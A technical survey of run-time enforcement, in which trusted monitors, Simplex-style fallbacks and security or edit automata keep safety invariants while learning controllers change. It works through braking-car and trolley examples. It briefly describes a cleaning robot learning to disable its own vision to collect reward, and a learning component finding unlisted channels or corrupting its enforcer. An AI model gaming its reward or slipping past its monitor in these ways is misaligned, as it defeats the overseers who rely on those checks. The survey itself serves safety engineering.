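# Enforcing system invariants at run time while a learning component changes the system

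## Invariants, enforcement and systems that learn

Run-time enforcement means monitoring a system as it operates and intervening whenever its next action would violate a property its designers want to keep. Engineers apply it to drones, cars, industrial controllers and, more recently, software agents that run on language models. It matters most when the system contains a learning component, a part whose parameters, policy, rules or code change with the data that arrive during operation.

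Such a part is hard to verify by ordinary methods because it keeps changing after release. A team can analyse a controller, prove that it never lets a car hit an obstacle, and release it. If the controller goes on learning, a few weeks later its parameters differ from the ones the team analysed. The proof is still valid for the original controller, but it may not hold for the one now running.

Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi (2018), in *Keeping Intelligence under Control*, wrote that machine learning "moves control from the developers to the system hands", so the developer can no longer ensure that the system will respect its important properties. Software engineers had already met a milder form of this problem. Cheng, Eder and colleagues (2015), in *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems*, observed that developers traditionally gain confidence in a system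 before release, through design analysis and testing, but that when software modifies its own behaviour, some of this work must happen at run time. De Niz (2020), in *Runtime-Assurance for AI*, distinguishes "trained" from "evolving" machine learning. A trained network gets its weights from a completed learning phase, and tools exist to analyse the network itself. An evolving network changes its computation at run time, so its final form can't be analysed at design time, and de Niz proposes putting a checker around it. Regulators face the same problem. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, write that certifying a snapshot from before deployment is poorly suited to systems that receive updates and whose surroundings drift.

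### Properties that a running system can keep

A state is a full description of the system at one moment. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. An action, such as a braking command, takes the system from one state to the next. An invariant is a property that is true in every state the system reaches.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", such as two processes entering the same critical section at once. An execution that breaks the property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair it. A liveness property requires that some "good thing" eventually happens, such as a program terminating. No finite stretch of behaviour can break it, because the good thing may still happen. They proved that every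 property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. An invariant, such as "two robots never collide", is the simplest kind of safety property because the bad thing shows in a single state. "Whenever the first signal rises, the second rises within five steps" is also a safety property, but checking it requires remembering earlier states.

This distinction matters in practice because a program that watches a system only has a finite record of its behavior. Under the classic definitions, as *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains, such a record can refute a safety property but never a liveness property. In an example from Mallozzi and colleagues, an observer can never catch a car breaking the rule that it must eventually turn left once its left signal is on, but can catch it breaking a rule that it must turn within ten seconds. *Hints and Principles for Computer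 System Design* (2020) remarks that most requirements people care about have the second form, since a promise of a result "eventually" is not very useful.

A monitor is a program that observes a running system and reports whether a property holds. An enforcer is a monitor that can also block, replace or add actions to keep the property true. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026), which uses adaptive cruise control as its test case, describes an enforcer that can suppress a command, delay it or insert a new one at any instant. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), an enforcer counters bad behaviour before it happens, whereas run-time adaptation may let a violation occur and then limit its effects.

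"Before it happens" does not specify how long before. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that enforcers for conventional software usually change the system's behaviour only at the moment the record would start to violate the specification. This may be too late for a learner that controls something physical.

### A car that has to stop

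A car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 50 m ahead and can brake at b = 5 m/s². The desired property is that the gap stays above zero.

Suppose that the car holds its speed until the gap is 30 m. A monitor that checks whether the gap is above zero detects no violation, but a crash is already unavoidable. Braking at rate b reduces the square of the speed by 2b for every metre travelled, so a car at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s with b = 5 m/s², that is 40 m. Even with the brakes fully on for the remaining 30 m, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s.

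The condition "gap at least v²/(2b)" behaves differently. Under full braking, each metre of travel lowers the gap by one metre and lowers the stopping distance by one metre as well. If the condition holds when braking starts, it therefore holds until the car stands still. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) proves the matching statement in both directions: a braking car stays before its stopping point if and only if v² is at most 2b times the remaining distance. The condition thus picks out all the states from which braking can save the car, and the paper adds that it would make no sense to hold a controller responsible for any others. (At exactly 40 m the car comes to rest against the obstacle at zero speed; a real design adds a margin.)

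*Using TLC to Check Inductive Invariance* (Lamport, 2018) describes the general method for proving that a property is an invariant. The proof uses a formula that is true in every initial state, stays true after any step from a state where it is true, and implies the property. Such a formula is called an inductive invariant. Lamport notes that the properties people care about are seldom inductive themselves. The property "gap above zero" is a fair example.

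Lamport's second condition requires every step the program can take to keep the formula true. A system controlled by a learning component cannot meet this condition, because the component might propose anything, including full throttle at 41 m. With an enforcer, a weaker condition is enough. In each state where the formula is true, at least one available action must keep it true, and the enforcer discards the actions that do not. A formula that meets this weaker condition counts as inductive for an enforced system. De Niz, Andersson and Moreno base their method on the same idea in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. They define "enforceable states" as those from which some action leads to another enforceable state. For a drone that must remain inside a virtual fence, these are all the positions inside the fence except those in a border strip, where the drone would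 be too close to stop in time.

The fallback is a simple controller or command that engineers have checked separately. It takes over when no proposed action is acceptable. The safe set consists of the states from which the fallback can keep the invariant true from then on. For the car, the fallback is full braking, and the safe set is every combination of gap and speed in which the gap is at least v²/(2b).

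Controllers act at intervals, so an enforcer has to check the effect of each command one interval ahead. Suppose the car's controller issues a command every half second. Holding 20 m/s for that time uses 10 m and leaves 40 m, which is exactly the stopping distance, so the enforcer can allow the command. At the next decision, it can allow only full braking. If the car instead accelerated at 2 m/s², it would have 39.75 m left at a speed of 21 m/s and would need 44.1 m to stop, so the enforcer blocks that command. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) describes a safety controller that tests whether the distance covers the minimal safe distance for one decision cycle. In one run, it passes the ordinary driving commands through for 4.15 seconds, then overrides them and brakes at 5 m/s².

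### What learning can change

Much of the work on enforcement around learners concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state, performs an action and receives a number, the reward. It gradually forms a policy, a function from observations to actions, that should collect as much reward as possible in the long run. To find a good policy, it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. Some agents build a model of their surroundings and plan with it. Könighofer and colleagues note that agents without such a model, called model-free, have to go through many unsafe behaviours to learn that these are unsafe. A badly chosen reward is another hazard. Mallozzi and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward whenever it sees no mess and so might learn to disable its own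 vision.

In the simplest case, learning changes the policy. The car learns to brake later than it did at release because braking late saved time.

Learning can also change the model of the world, such as the estimate of how hard the car can brake on a particular road, or it can change explicit rules and code. *Feature-Model-Guided Online Learning for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2019) describes both kinds of change in software that adjusts itself to new conditions. The learner updates a store of knowledge, which may hold analytical models of the system and its environment or rules for adapting. A survey, *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021), found that designers use learning to keep both models and rules up to date. Its topics for future research include what bounds on guarantees remain when a system uses learning.

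Enforcement is hardest when learning also changes the enforcer. Könighofer and colleagues discuss a design by Fisac and others that measures disturbances during operation and adjusts the enforcer so that it restricts the learner no more than necessary. When disturbances suddenly grow, the enforcer lags behind and the system is temporarily unsafe. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026) goes further and lets an untrusted learned component propose changes to the rules that the monitor checks.

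### Checking actions and checking updates

Designers can enforce invariants at two points. An action check tests each proposed action before the system executes it, and an update check tests each learned change before it takes effect.

In de Niz, Andersson and Moreno's version of an action check, every state has a set of safe actions. If the proposed action is in the set, the enforcer passes it on unchanged; if not, the enforcer substitutes some member of the set. The rule doesn't refer to the learner's weights, training data or history, which makes the approach attractive for a component that keeps changing. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, describe the intended benefit. The safety argument is about the gate that checks actions, so developers can retrain or replace the component that proposes them without repeating the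 argument. They also find that a common way of building such gates fails to provide this benefit.

The check has to finish in time at every step. De Niz and colleagues had trouble guaranteeing this for a small drone. A person flew it with a game controller, standing in for an algorithm whose behaviour nobody can model in advance, while the enforcer computed its answers with a general-purpose logic solver. They never obtained a guaranteed upper limit on the solver's running time. When it took too long, a second enforcer, triggered by the clock, made the drone hover, and the drone stayed inside the fence. Mallozzi and colleagues describe the same problem for cars. A monitor that works out whether a car can cross a junction within two seconds may finish after the light has turned red, and a faster monitor may miss the bulky object a pedestrian is carrying.

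An update check runs less often than an action check and can usually take longer, but it has to cover far more. Suppose the car learns the rule "start full braking at 35 m". The rule is harmless at 18 m/s, because the car stops in 32.4 m, but it causes a crash at 20 m/s, when the car needs 40 m. An action check only has to consider the car's current speed, so at 20 m/s it would override the new rule at 40 m. An update check has to examine every speed at which the car might apply the rule. How much work this takes depends on the update. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a new version which still honours its interface contract (the written statement of what a component may assume and what it must deliver) may need only local re-examination, while a change to the boundary between components can invalidate several safety claims at once. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and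 Assurance Cases* (2025) therefore treats "evolution time", when engineers revise the safety argument after deployment, as a separate phase from design time and run time.

A sound action check can be enough when learning changes only the policy, but not when learning can alter the enforcer's model or rules, because the check itself can then change. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* requires a proposed rule to pass a separate certification step before it takes effect. This step is partly symbolic and partly statistical, and does not depend on how the proposal arose. De Niz warned in a 2020 talk that a bug or an attack in the untrusted part can also corrupt the enforcer. He proposed isolating the enforcer's memory and timing with a small verified hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system.

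### The price of strictness

*Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* observes that "Code that does nothing satisfies every safety spec". Similarly, an enforcer that keeps a car parked will prevent it from hitting obstacles. An enforcer's safety record is therefore not very informative without a measure of its conservatism, the extent to which it blocks actions or changes that would have been safe.

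The car shows how the two conflict. Suppose the brakes can manage 5 m/s², but the designers worry about rain and build the enforcer for 4. The enforcer now calculates a stopping distance of 50 m and brakes immediately, although the car has 10 m to spare. If the learner discovers that braking later is better, it can never use the discovery. If the enforcer instead assumes 5 m/s² and the wet road gives only 4, it lets the car approach to 40 m. The car needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. In both cases the enforcer's algebra is correct, but the deceleration it assumes is wrong.

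Könighofer and colleagues consider some conservatism unavoidable when an enforcer guards a black box. They attribute much of it to the simplified models that make checking computationally feasible, and add that such a model may be wrong for complex applications.

A modeling error can be hard to notice while working on a proof. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) gives an example similar to the car. Its environment model excludes obstacle positions too close for any car to brake in time, which sounds reasonable because no controller could prevent a collision there. But the model also picks a new obstacle position in each iteration of the control loop, so as a faulty controller drives on, the obstacle moves to leave the car room to stop. The proof then succeeds with the weak invariant that the car has not passed the obstacle. The paper warns against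 concluding from this proof that the controller is safe.

Learning can reduce conservatism, but it adds an assumption. A car that measured its own braking as it drove could in time replace the cautious 4 m/s² with, say, 4.8 m/s² and recover more than 8 of the 10 m. The guarantee would then depend on that measurement and on the road ahead being like the road where the car took it.

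## Trusted monitors around untrusted components, 1995 to 2005

One early reason to place a small trusted program around a larger untrusted one was that some factories could not risk changing their software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to improve yield and quality with a minor software change. The technician who wrote the control programs had left, and the last attempt to modify them had shut down the whole process, so the line manager persuaded the company not to try.

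An enforcer works in much the same way whether an engineer or a learning algorithm has changed the controller. The Simplex architecture that Sha and colleagues proposed therefore needs few changes to handle learning components.

### The upgrade paradox

The standard protection against faults was replication, in which several computers ran the same program and the plant received the majority output. This helps when a computer breaks, but not when the program contains a mistake, because every copy has the same mistake. Replication also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers install a better program on one of three computers, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they install it on two, its output always wins, even when it is wrong.

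Voting among copies of a learning component would have similar problems. The copies can pick up the same error if they learn from the same data. When they learn from different data, their behavior diverges, and voting provides no way to tell a useful difference from a fault.

Sha and colleagues replaced identical copies with what they call analytic redundancy. Two components are analytically redundant if both satisfy a given set of requirements, even when their outputs differ. A pressurised cabin and an oxygen mask are analytically redundant because either can keep passengers alive at high altitude. The requirements cover the data a controller samples, the commands it issues and the state of the plant (the physical process under control). They do not cover the controller's internal state, so programs with different designs can meet them.

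### A complex controller and a simple one

Sha and colleagues divide the plant's states into three classes. Operational states are those the application needs to do its work, mishap states involve damage or injury, and all other states are hazardous. A safety device takes over when the plant leaves the operational states, much as a circuit breaker trips when the current is too high.

For the car approaching an obstacle, the mishap is hitting it. Suppose the designers treat gaps above 60 m as operational at 20 m/s. Every shorter gap is then hazardous, but an enforcer only has to keep the car within the safe set, whose edge is at 40 m.

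A Simplex system contains two controllers. The complex controller does the useful work and may have any number of errors. The simple controller only has to keep the plant safe, and engineers verify it in advance, so it can serve as the fallback. A small decision program, also verified, monitors the plant and switches to the fallback when necessary. Later papers call these parts the advanced controller, the baseline controller and the decision module.

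In the 1995 design, a complex controller guarded in this way has no direct connection to the plant. All its outside communication passes through a trusted "safety unit", which can cut it off. The controller normally runs in its own area of memory, so a programming error in it cannot overwrite the safety unit. The safety unit can also have a higher priority on the processor, so a complex controller stuck in a loop cannot use up the time the safety unit needs.

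Engineers replace a controller in stages. The system starts the new version and supplies it with live data, but only monitors its output. When the output has settled, the system turns the old version off and the new one on. This basic update check can catch a controller whose output never settles, but it covers only the states the plant happens to visit during the trial, so the safety unit is still needed afterwards. Sha and colleagues expected designers to relax some run-time checks as the risk of a new component decreased. That is harder to justify for a component that keeps learning, because earlier versions of it produced part of its good record.

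They also designed a version for three computers. One computer, the leader, controls the plant while the other two check whether it meets the requirements, and a majority can remove it. They give a theorem that removal takes at most twice the longest sampling period after the violation becomes detectable. If the car's computers sampled every half second, removal could take one second. A car at 20 m/s would travel 20 m in that time, so the safety margin would have to include that distance.

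Sha and colleagues built two demonstrations. In one, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless its base keeps moving to correct it. They invited audience members to change the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked at the application level. They reported that control could get better but not worse. The other demonstration used three computers and, by their account, also withstood attacks by someone with full administrator rights on one of them. They make no such claim for the single-computer version, which matters because a learning component might alter more than its own policy.

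*Dependable system upgrade* (1998) shows that analytically redundant controllers allow real-time control software to be upgraded while it is running. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applies Simplex to plasma-enhanced chemical vapour deposition, a standard step in semiconductor manufacturing that uses an electrically excited gas to deposit thin films. Simplex had previously been used on a laboratory pendulum, but its designers had intended it for industrial processes of this kind.

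### The switching rule

In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) give a two-part test for when the decision program should switch. Every state the system can reach before the next decision must be safe, and the system must be able to recover from every state it could be in at the time of that decision. If either condition fails, the decision program switches.

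The car makes this concrete. It travels at speed v with a gap g to the obstacle, it can brake at b, and a command to accelerate at a applies for one step of length T. During the step it covers vT + aT²/2, and at the end its speed is v + aT. The enforcer admits the command if

g − vT − aT²/2 ≥ (v + aT)²/(2b).

The left side is the remaining gap and the right side is the distance the car would then need to stop. (As long as the car moves forward, a gap that is large enough at the end of the step was also large enough during it, so this one inequality covers both parts of the condition.) With the same figures as before (v = 20 m/s, g = 50 m, b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.5 s), the rule gives these results for the two commands already considered and for gentle braking:

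| Command | Gap left | New speed | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 39.75 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | refused |
| Hold speed | 40 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | just admitted |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 40.25 m | 19 m/s | 36.1 m | admitted |

The inequality does not refer to the controller that proposed the command, so the guarantee holds however learning changes that controller. The guarantee depends on the braking rate b, the measured gap and speed, and the enforcer finishing its calculation in time.

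A decision program that reads only the state of the plant, and not the proposed command, needs a stricter rule because it has to allow for the worst command the complex controller could issue. Suppose the engine can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s². At 20 m/s the car might cover 10.25 m in the next half second and then need 44.1 m to stop, so the decision program has to start braking whenever the gap is less than 54.35 m. An enforcer that reads the command can let the car hold its speed until the gap shrinks to 50 m, so the stricter rule adds 4.35 m of margin that the car doesn't need when holding its speed. But the stricter rule depends only on the engine's limits, which learning cannot change.

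### A safe set from a Lyapunov function

For the car, the safe set follows from the formula for stopping distance. Most plants have no such formula, so control engineers often use a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the desired resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases while a given controller is running. The states where this quantity is at most c therefore form a region that the plant cannot leave under that controller.

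Consider a trolley on a rail that must stay within 1 m of the midpoint. Let x be its distance from the midpoint in metres, negative on the left, and v its velocity in metres per second. The fallback commands an acceleration of −x − v, which pulls the trolley towards the middle and damps its motion. Take V = x² + v². While the fallback is in charge, V changes at the rate

2xv + 2v(−x − v) = −2v²,

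which is never positive. So if V is at most 1 when the fallback takes over, it remains at most 1. Since x² cannot be larger than V, the trolley stays within 1 m of the midpoint. The set of states with x² + v² ≤ 1 can thus serve as the safe set. The motor also has to be strong enough, and in this set the fallback never asks for more than √2, or about 1.4, m/s².

A safe set found this way can leave out states that are safe. Suppose the trolley is 0.9 m left of the midpoint and moving towards it at 0.5 m/s. Then V is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, so the state lies outside the set, although the fallback would bring the trolley safely to the middle. An enforcer using this set would block any command leading to that state. A different V might include the state but leave out others.

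Finding a good V by hand is difficult when a plant has many variables. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that a computer can find one if the plant responds linearly to its state and commands and the limits on its state are also linear. Designers then get both the fallback and the switching rule by solving a linear matrix inequality, a standard optimisation problem in which the unknown is a matrix. In the usual method, this matrix defines V and the safe set is an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of the trolley's circle. Mehmood and colleagues write that there is no direct method for other plants. Even in the linear case, the result holds only while the plant responds as the model predicts. Enforcers for plants whose dynamics change came later.

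### Stopping a program

Computer security developed a parallel theory. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt it before a step that would break the policy. Firewalls and operating system access controls are mechanisms of this kind.

Schneider describes such mechanisms with security automata. An automaton is an abstract machine that is always in one of a set of states and moves between them according to its inputs. One of his examples enforces the rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. If the rule covers only secret files, the automaton has two states, "no secret read" and "secret read", and starts in the first. Before each step of the program, the enforcer passes a description of that step to the automaton. Reading a secret file moves the automaton to "secret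 read". Any other step leaves its state unchanged, except that "secret read" has no transition for sending a message. If the program tries to send one in that state, the enforcer halts the program.

Like the switching rule, this procedure does not depend on how the program arrives at its next step. The automaton always produces the same result for the same record, unlike the probabilistic judges that developers later placed around language-model agents.

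Schneider shows that enforcers of this kind can enforce only safety properties. They must decide using only the steps a single execution has already taken and the one it is about to take. They therefore cannot enforce policies that compare executions. For example, whether a program leaks information about a secret can depend on what it would have output if the secret had been different. An enforcer also cannot allow a violation that the program might later correct, because the program may end first. When an enforcer rejects an execution, it must do so after a finite number of steps. A policy that meets all these conditions is a safety property. In another of his examples, an automaton prevents a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop.

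However, these enforcers cannot enforce every safety property. One example is the rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite time. But an enforcer can only halt the program, which does not stop the clock, so the wait can still exceed the limit. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting the program also stops the count and prevents the violation. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the theory by separating the actions an enforcer can control from those it can only observe.

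This exception explains why Simplex needs a second controller. An enforcer for a rule about sending messages can prevent a violation by halting the program in any state where none has yet occurred. But a car keeps rolling after its control program halts, so its enforcer needs a fallback that acts on the world, and a safe set for determining how long that fallback will still work.

The automaton's tests must also be ones that a computer can always finish. Schneider allows the automaton infinitely many states, but a real enforcer has finite memory. He gives the example of a rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which requires storing a number that can grow without limit. He did not expect the memory limit to matter much in practice, because the policies that real systems enforce need little storage.

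He was more concerned about the link between the automaton and the actual system. The rule against sending works only if the enforcer recognises every way the program can send a message, and some may be hard to find. This is a particular problem with a learning component. A fixed program uses the channels its authors gave it, but a component that learns by trial and error may find one that nobody listed. The automaton would then enforce its rule correctly, but on an incomplete record of the program's actions. The program must also be unable to write to the automaton's variables or transitions. Simplex meets the same requirement by keeping the controllers in separate memory.

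### Suppressing and inserting actions

Halting a program over one forbidden message is a severe response. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) treat an enforcer as an editor that receives the program's stream of actions and passes on a possibly different stream. A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's automaton. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, so in the secret file example it would discard the message and let the program continue. An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions. If a program must release a resource within ten steps of acquiring it, the automaton could add a missing release at the tenth step. An edit automaton can both drop and insert actions.

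An edit automaton can combine these abilities to enforce some properties that are not safety properties. Suppose every message that leaves a system must have an entry in a log, and the program sends first and logs afterwards. An enforcer that can only halt has to stop the program at the message, because the program might end before it writes the entry. An edit automaton can withhold the message until the program writes the entry and then pass on both in their original order, so the message is not sent if the program never writes the entry.

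Ligatti and colleagues require a good enforcer to be sound and transparent. An enforcer is sound if all its observable output obeys the policy. It is transparent if it preserves the meaning of executions that already obey the policy. They say that an automaton enforces a policy "conservatively" if it is sound but not necessarily transparent, so even an automaton that outputs nothing can qualify. Transparency is an early formal version of the requirement that an enforcer should not block harmless behaviour.

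The amount of editing that transparency permits depends on the application. In the strictest version, called precise enforcement, the automaton lets each valid action through before it considers the next one. Interactive programs often need this, because they wait for the result of one action before choosing another. The looser version, effective enforcement, allows changes that don't affect meaning, such as dropping the second of two commands to close the same file. An edit automaton that withholds a message until the log entry arrives is acceptable only under the looser version. If the program waits for a reply to the message before it writes the log entry, the message is never sent and the entry is never written.

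Physical systems leave even less room for holding actions back, because a braking command that arrives two seconds late has a different effect. *Runtime Enforcement for Component-Based Systems* (Charafeddine, El-Harake and colleagues, 2014) criticises earlier enforcers for storing bad events without any way to cancel them. Its enforcer instead prevents the bad step. The paper ranks properties by how many steps a system may deviate before the enforcer has to intervene, and shows that this number is one for safety properties.

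Ligatti and colleagues list other situations in which an enforcer fails. It cannot insert an action that needs a password it does not have, and it cannot edit an action that goes directly from the program to a hardware device. In a real-time system, it may not have enough time to work out the right edit.

Enforcers that only halt programs are easy to combine. Schneider points out that two of them running together enforce both policies, because stopping a program earlier never breaks a safety property. Enforcers with active fallbacks are harder to combine, because one fallback may rely on a guarantee that another component does not provide. Phan and colleagues give the example of a small rover that must never run out of power. When the battery is low, the mission planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last charging station. This is safe only if the return trip uses no more energy than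 the outward trip did. The navigation component's fallback guarantees that but its complex controller does not, so the navigation component has to switch to its fallback whenever the planner does. Checking each component separately would miss this dependency, and a system with several learning components could contain many like it.

### When nobody can prove the fallback safe

Simplex lets designers leave the complex controller unverified, but they still have to verify the simple one. This is manageable for a car that can stop, but it may be as hard as the original problem for a group of aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. Neural Simplex, a later version for neural-network controllers that retrain during operation, still needs a fallback controller verified in advance.

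Mehmood and colleagues remove this requirement by checking individual plans at run time instead of verifying a controller in advance. At each step, the complex controller proposes one command. An unverified fallback controller then adds commands after it to form a plan that should end in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is safe, the module stores it and executes its first command. If the plan is unsafe or the simulation takes too long, the module discards it and executes the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

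For example, the car might be travelling at 20 m/s with 50 m to go, and each step might last half a second. The complex controller proposes to hold speed for one step, and the fallback controller adds eight steps of full braking. In simulation, the car covers 10 m at constant speed and 40 m while braking, so the plan just passes the check. One step later, the complex controller proposes to accelerate, and the fallback controller adds no braking because of a bug. The new plan fails the check, so the car carries out the eight braking commands still stored from the previous plan.

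The proof is by induction. If the system starts with a safe plan, and the module replaces a plan only with another safe plan, then the system always has a safe plan from its current state. The proof assumes nothing about either controller, so both could keep learning. It does assume that the decision module's check is correct, which requires an accurate model of the plant.

Under a second theorem, on transparency, the complex controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe way out, the fallback controller always finds a safe plan when there is one, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real components will seldom fully meet these conditions. The system stays safe with a poor fallback controller, but the enforcer rejects more good commands because the fallback controller doesn't find a safe plan to follow them.

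Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulations. In the first, robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The researchers deliberately weakened both controllers by cutting their calculations short. With twelve robots, the decision module rejected proposals ten times. All the robots reached their targets, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units. In separate runs with seven robots, the researchers added uncertainty about the robots' positions or movements, and the extra checking took about two milliseconds or less.

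The second simulation used F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The fallback controller used neural networks adapted from a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two come within 175 feet of each other, well under the 500-foot threshold for a near mid-air collision. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required distance of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen. In a test with four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, while Black-Box Simplex let them come as close as 1,600 feet and changed their routes much less.

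These are good results for components that fail on their own. But the aircraft were simulated, and the decision module predicted their paths with a model of the same simulated aircraft, so the tests show that the method copes with bad controllers but provide little evidence about how it copes with a bad model. The method also needs fast checks where it would otherwise need a proof, since a check that often runs out of time will keep sending the system back to old plans.

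### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

A verified monitor is usually simple, which limits how well it can distinguish real dangers from harmless situations. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. They start from Perception Simplex, an earlier design in which a verified obstacle detector guards a self-driving car against obstacles that its learned vision system misses. The detector uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. It provably finds any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. This guarantee gives a maximum speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the detector has no information about lanes and can only respond with a full stop, so a parked car in the next lane can make the vehicle stop.

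Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the safety layer and the learned planner. When the planner proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer can send back the constraint it violated, such as the location of an obstacle, and request another proposal. The safety layer checks the new proposal too, and uses its own safe action if the proposal fails. This adds no new assumption about the planner, because every action it proposes must still pass the check.

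More controversially, the safety layer also receives the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. It still brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes. Safety standards normally prohibit a safety layer from using unverified information. Bansal and colleagues permit it only if the learned component supplying the information neither feeds into the component being guarded nor receives anything from it. Lane detection meets this condition with respect to obstacle detection. A preprocessing stage that supplies the obstacle detector does not, since one fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues also exclude components that come after the obstacle detector, because the link would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

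In simulated tests with a stationary obstacle in an adjacent lane, Perception Simplex finished 1 route out of 10 and Synergistic Simplex finished 7. The unguarded learned driver finished all 10, and took about 10.5 seconds compared with about 15 for the guarded versions. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane and the learned system missed it, the unguarded driver crashed every time. Both guarded versions stopped every time but never finished the route. In a different simulator, sending constraints back to a planner that could accept them allowed the car to finish 29 of 39 routes. All the obstacles were stationary, so these results are weak evidence of how the systems would perform in busy traffic.

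Bansal and colleagues conclude that their design preserves the guarantee of Perception Simplex. That guarantee covers only the case in which obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. If both fail, the new link makes a crash more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lane fault alone causes a crash with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle causes one with probability 0.5 if nothing intervenes, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.4. When both kinds of detection fail, the paper's formulas then give a crash probability of 0.2 for Perception Simplex, 0.36 for Synergistic Simplex and 0.6 without a guard. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the higher risk and argue that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway.

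How much this matters depends on how often the two faults occur together. The condition on dependencies rules out a path from one detector to the other, but still allows both to fail from a common cause. In the tests, both outputs came from a single end-to-end driving model that used the same cameras and lidar. If such a model continued to learn after release, one bad update could degrade its lane and obstacle detection at the same time without changing the dependency graph.

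## Proving a change harmless before it is made, 2000 to 2007

The enforcers of the 1990s relied on action checks. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) developed an update check for robots and software agents that revise their plans while in use. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law, which forbids a robot to harm a human. This rule is too general to test, so Gordon has designers replace it with specific properties such as "Never delete a user's file".

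Blocking a forbidden action at run time would be simpler, but Gordon points out that it does not ensure the plan is still good without that action.

### Plans as finite automata

In Gordon's design, a plan is a finite-state automaton. Each state allows certain actions, and the agent's action and the actions it sees other agents take together determine the next state. The agent may pick any allowed action, so a check has to cover every choice.

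Her main example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. Rover F collects samples far away and delivers them to rover I, which carries them to the lander, L. F is either collecting or delivering, and I is either receiving or delivering. L is transmitting to Earth, pausing or receiving. Combining the three agents' plans gives a joint plan with 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states, in which all three agents act at every step.

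The agents have to satisfy two properties. The first, an invariant, is that I never delivers while L is transmitting. The second, which Gordon calls a response property, is that whenever F delivers (the trigger), L eventually receives (the response). The second is a liveness property, so no monitor could catch a violation. A check of the whole plan can, because a finite automaton describes all of the plan's infinite behaviours.

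The method is model checking, an exhaustive search of the states that the plan can reach. To check the invariant, the program starts from each initial state, follows every allowed joint action and marks the states it has visited. The plan fails if the program finds the forbidden action, and passes if it runs out of unvisited states without finding it. An infinite run through finitely many states must repeat some of them, so to check the response property, the program looks for a reachable cycle that the agents could go round forever after a trigger without producing the response. Gordon's checker found that the initial plans satisfy both properties. She doubts most readers could tell this by looking at the plans.

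An evolutionary algorithm can produce the initial plans by mutating random ones and keeping the best. Designers verify and repair these plans before release. After release, the agent keeps one plan and applies one mutation at a time, and each mutation has to pass a new check.

### Changes that need no second check

Rechecking takes time, so Gordon looked for mutations that can never break a property. She defined four basic mutations: deleting a transition between two states, narrowing the condition under which the agent takes a transition, adding a transition, and widening a transition's condition so that more actions trigger it.

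Deleting or narrowing a transition preserves every property the plan already satisfies. A plan amounts to a set of infinite action sequences, and it satisfies a property if every sequence in the set does. These changes can remove sequences but cannot create any, so if all the old sequences satisfied the property, the remaining ones do too. This is true even when the deleted transition lay on the path from a trigger to its response, which Gordon admits is surprising. If L's transmitter is damaged, for example, L can delete the transmit action and carry on without a new check.

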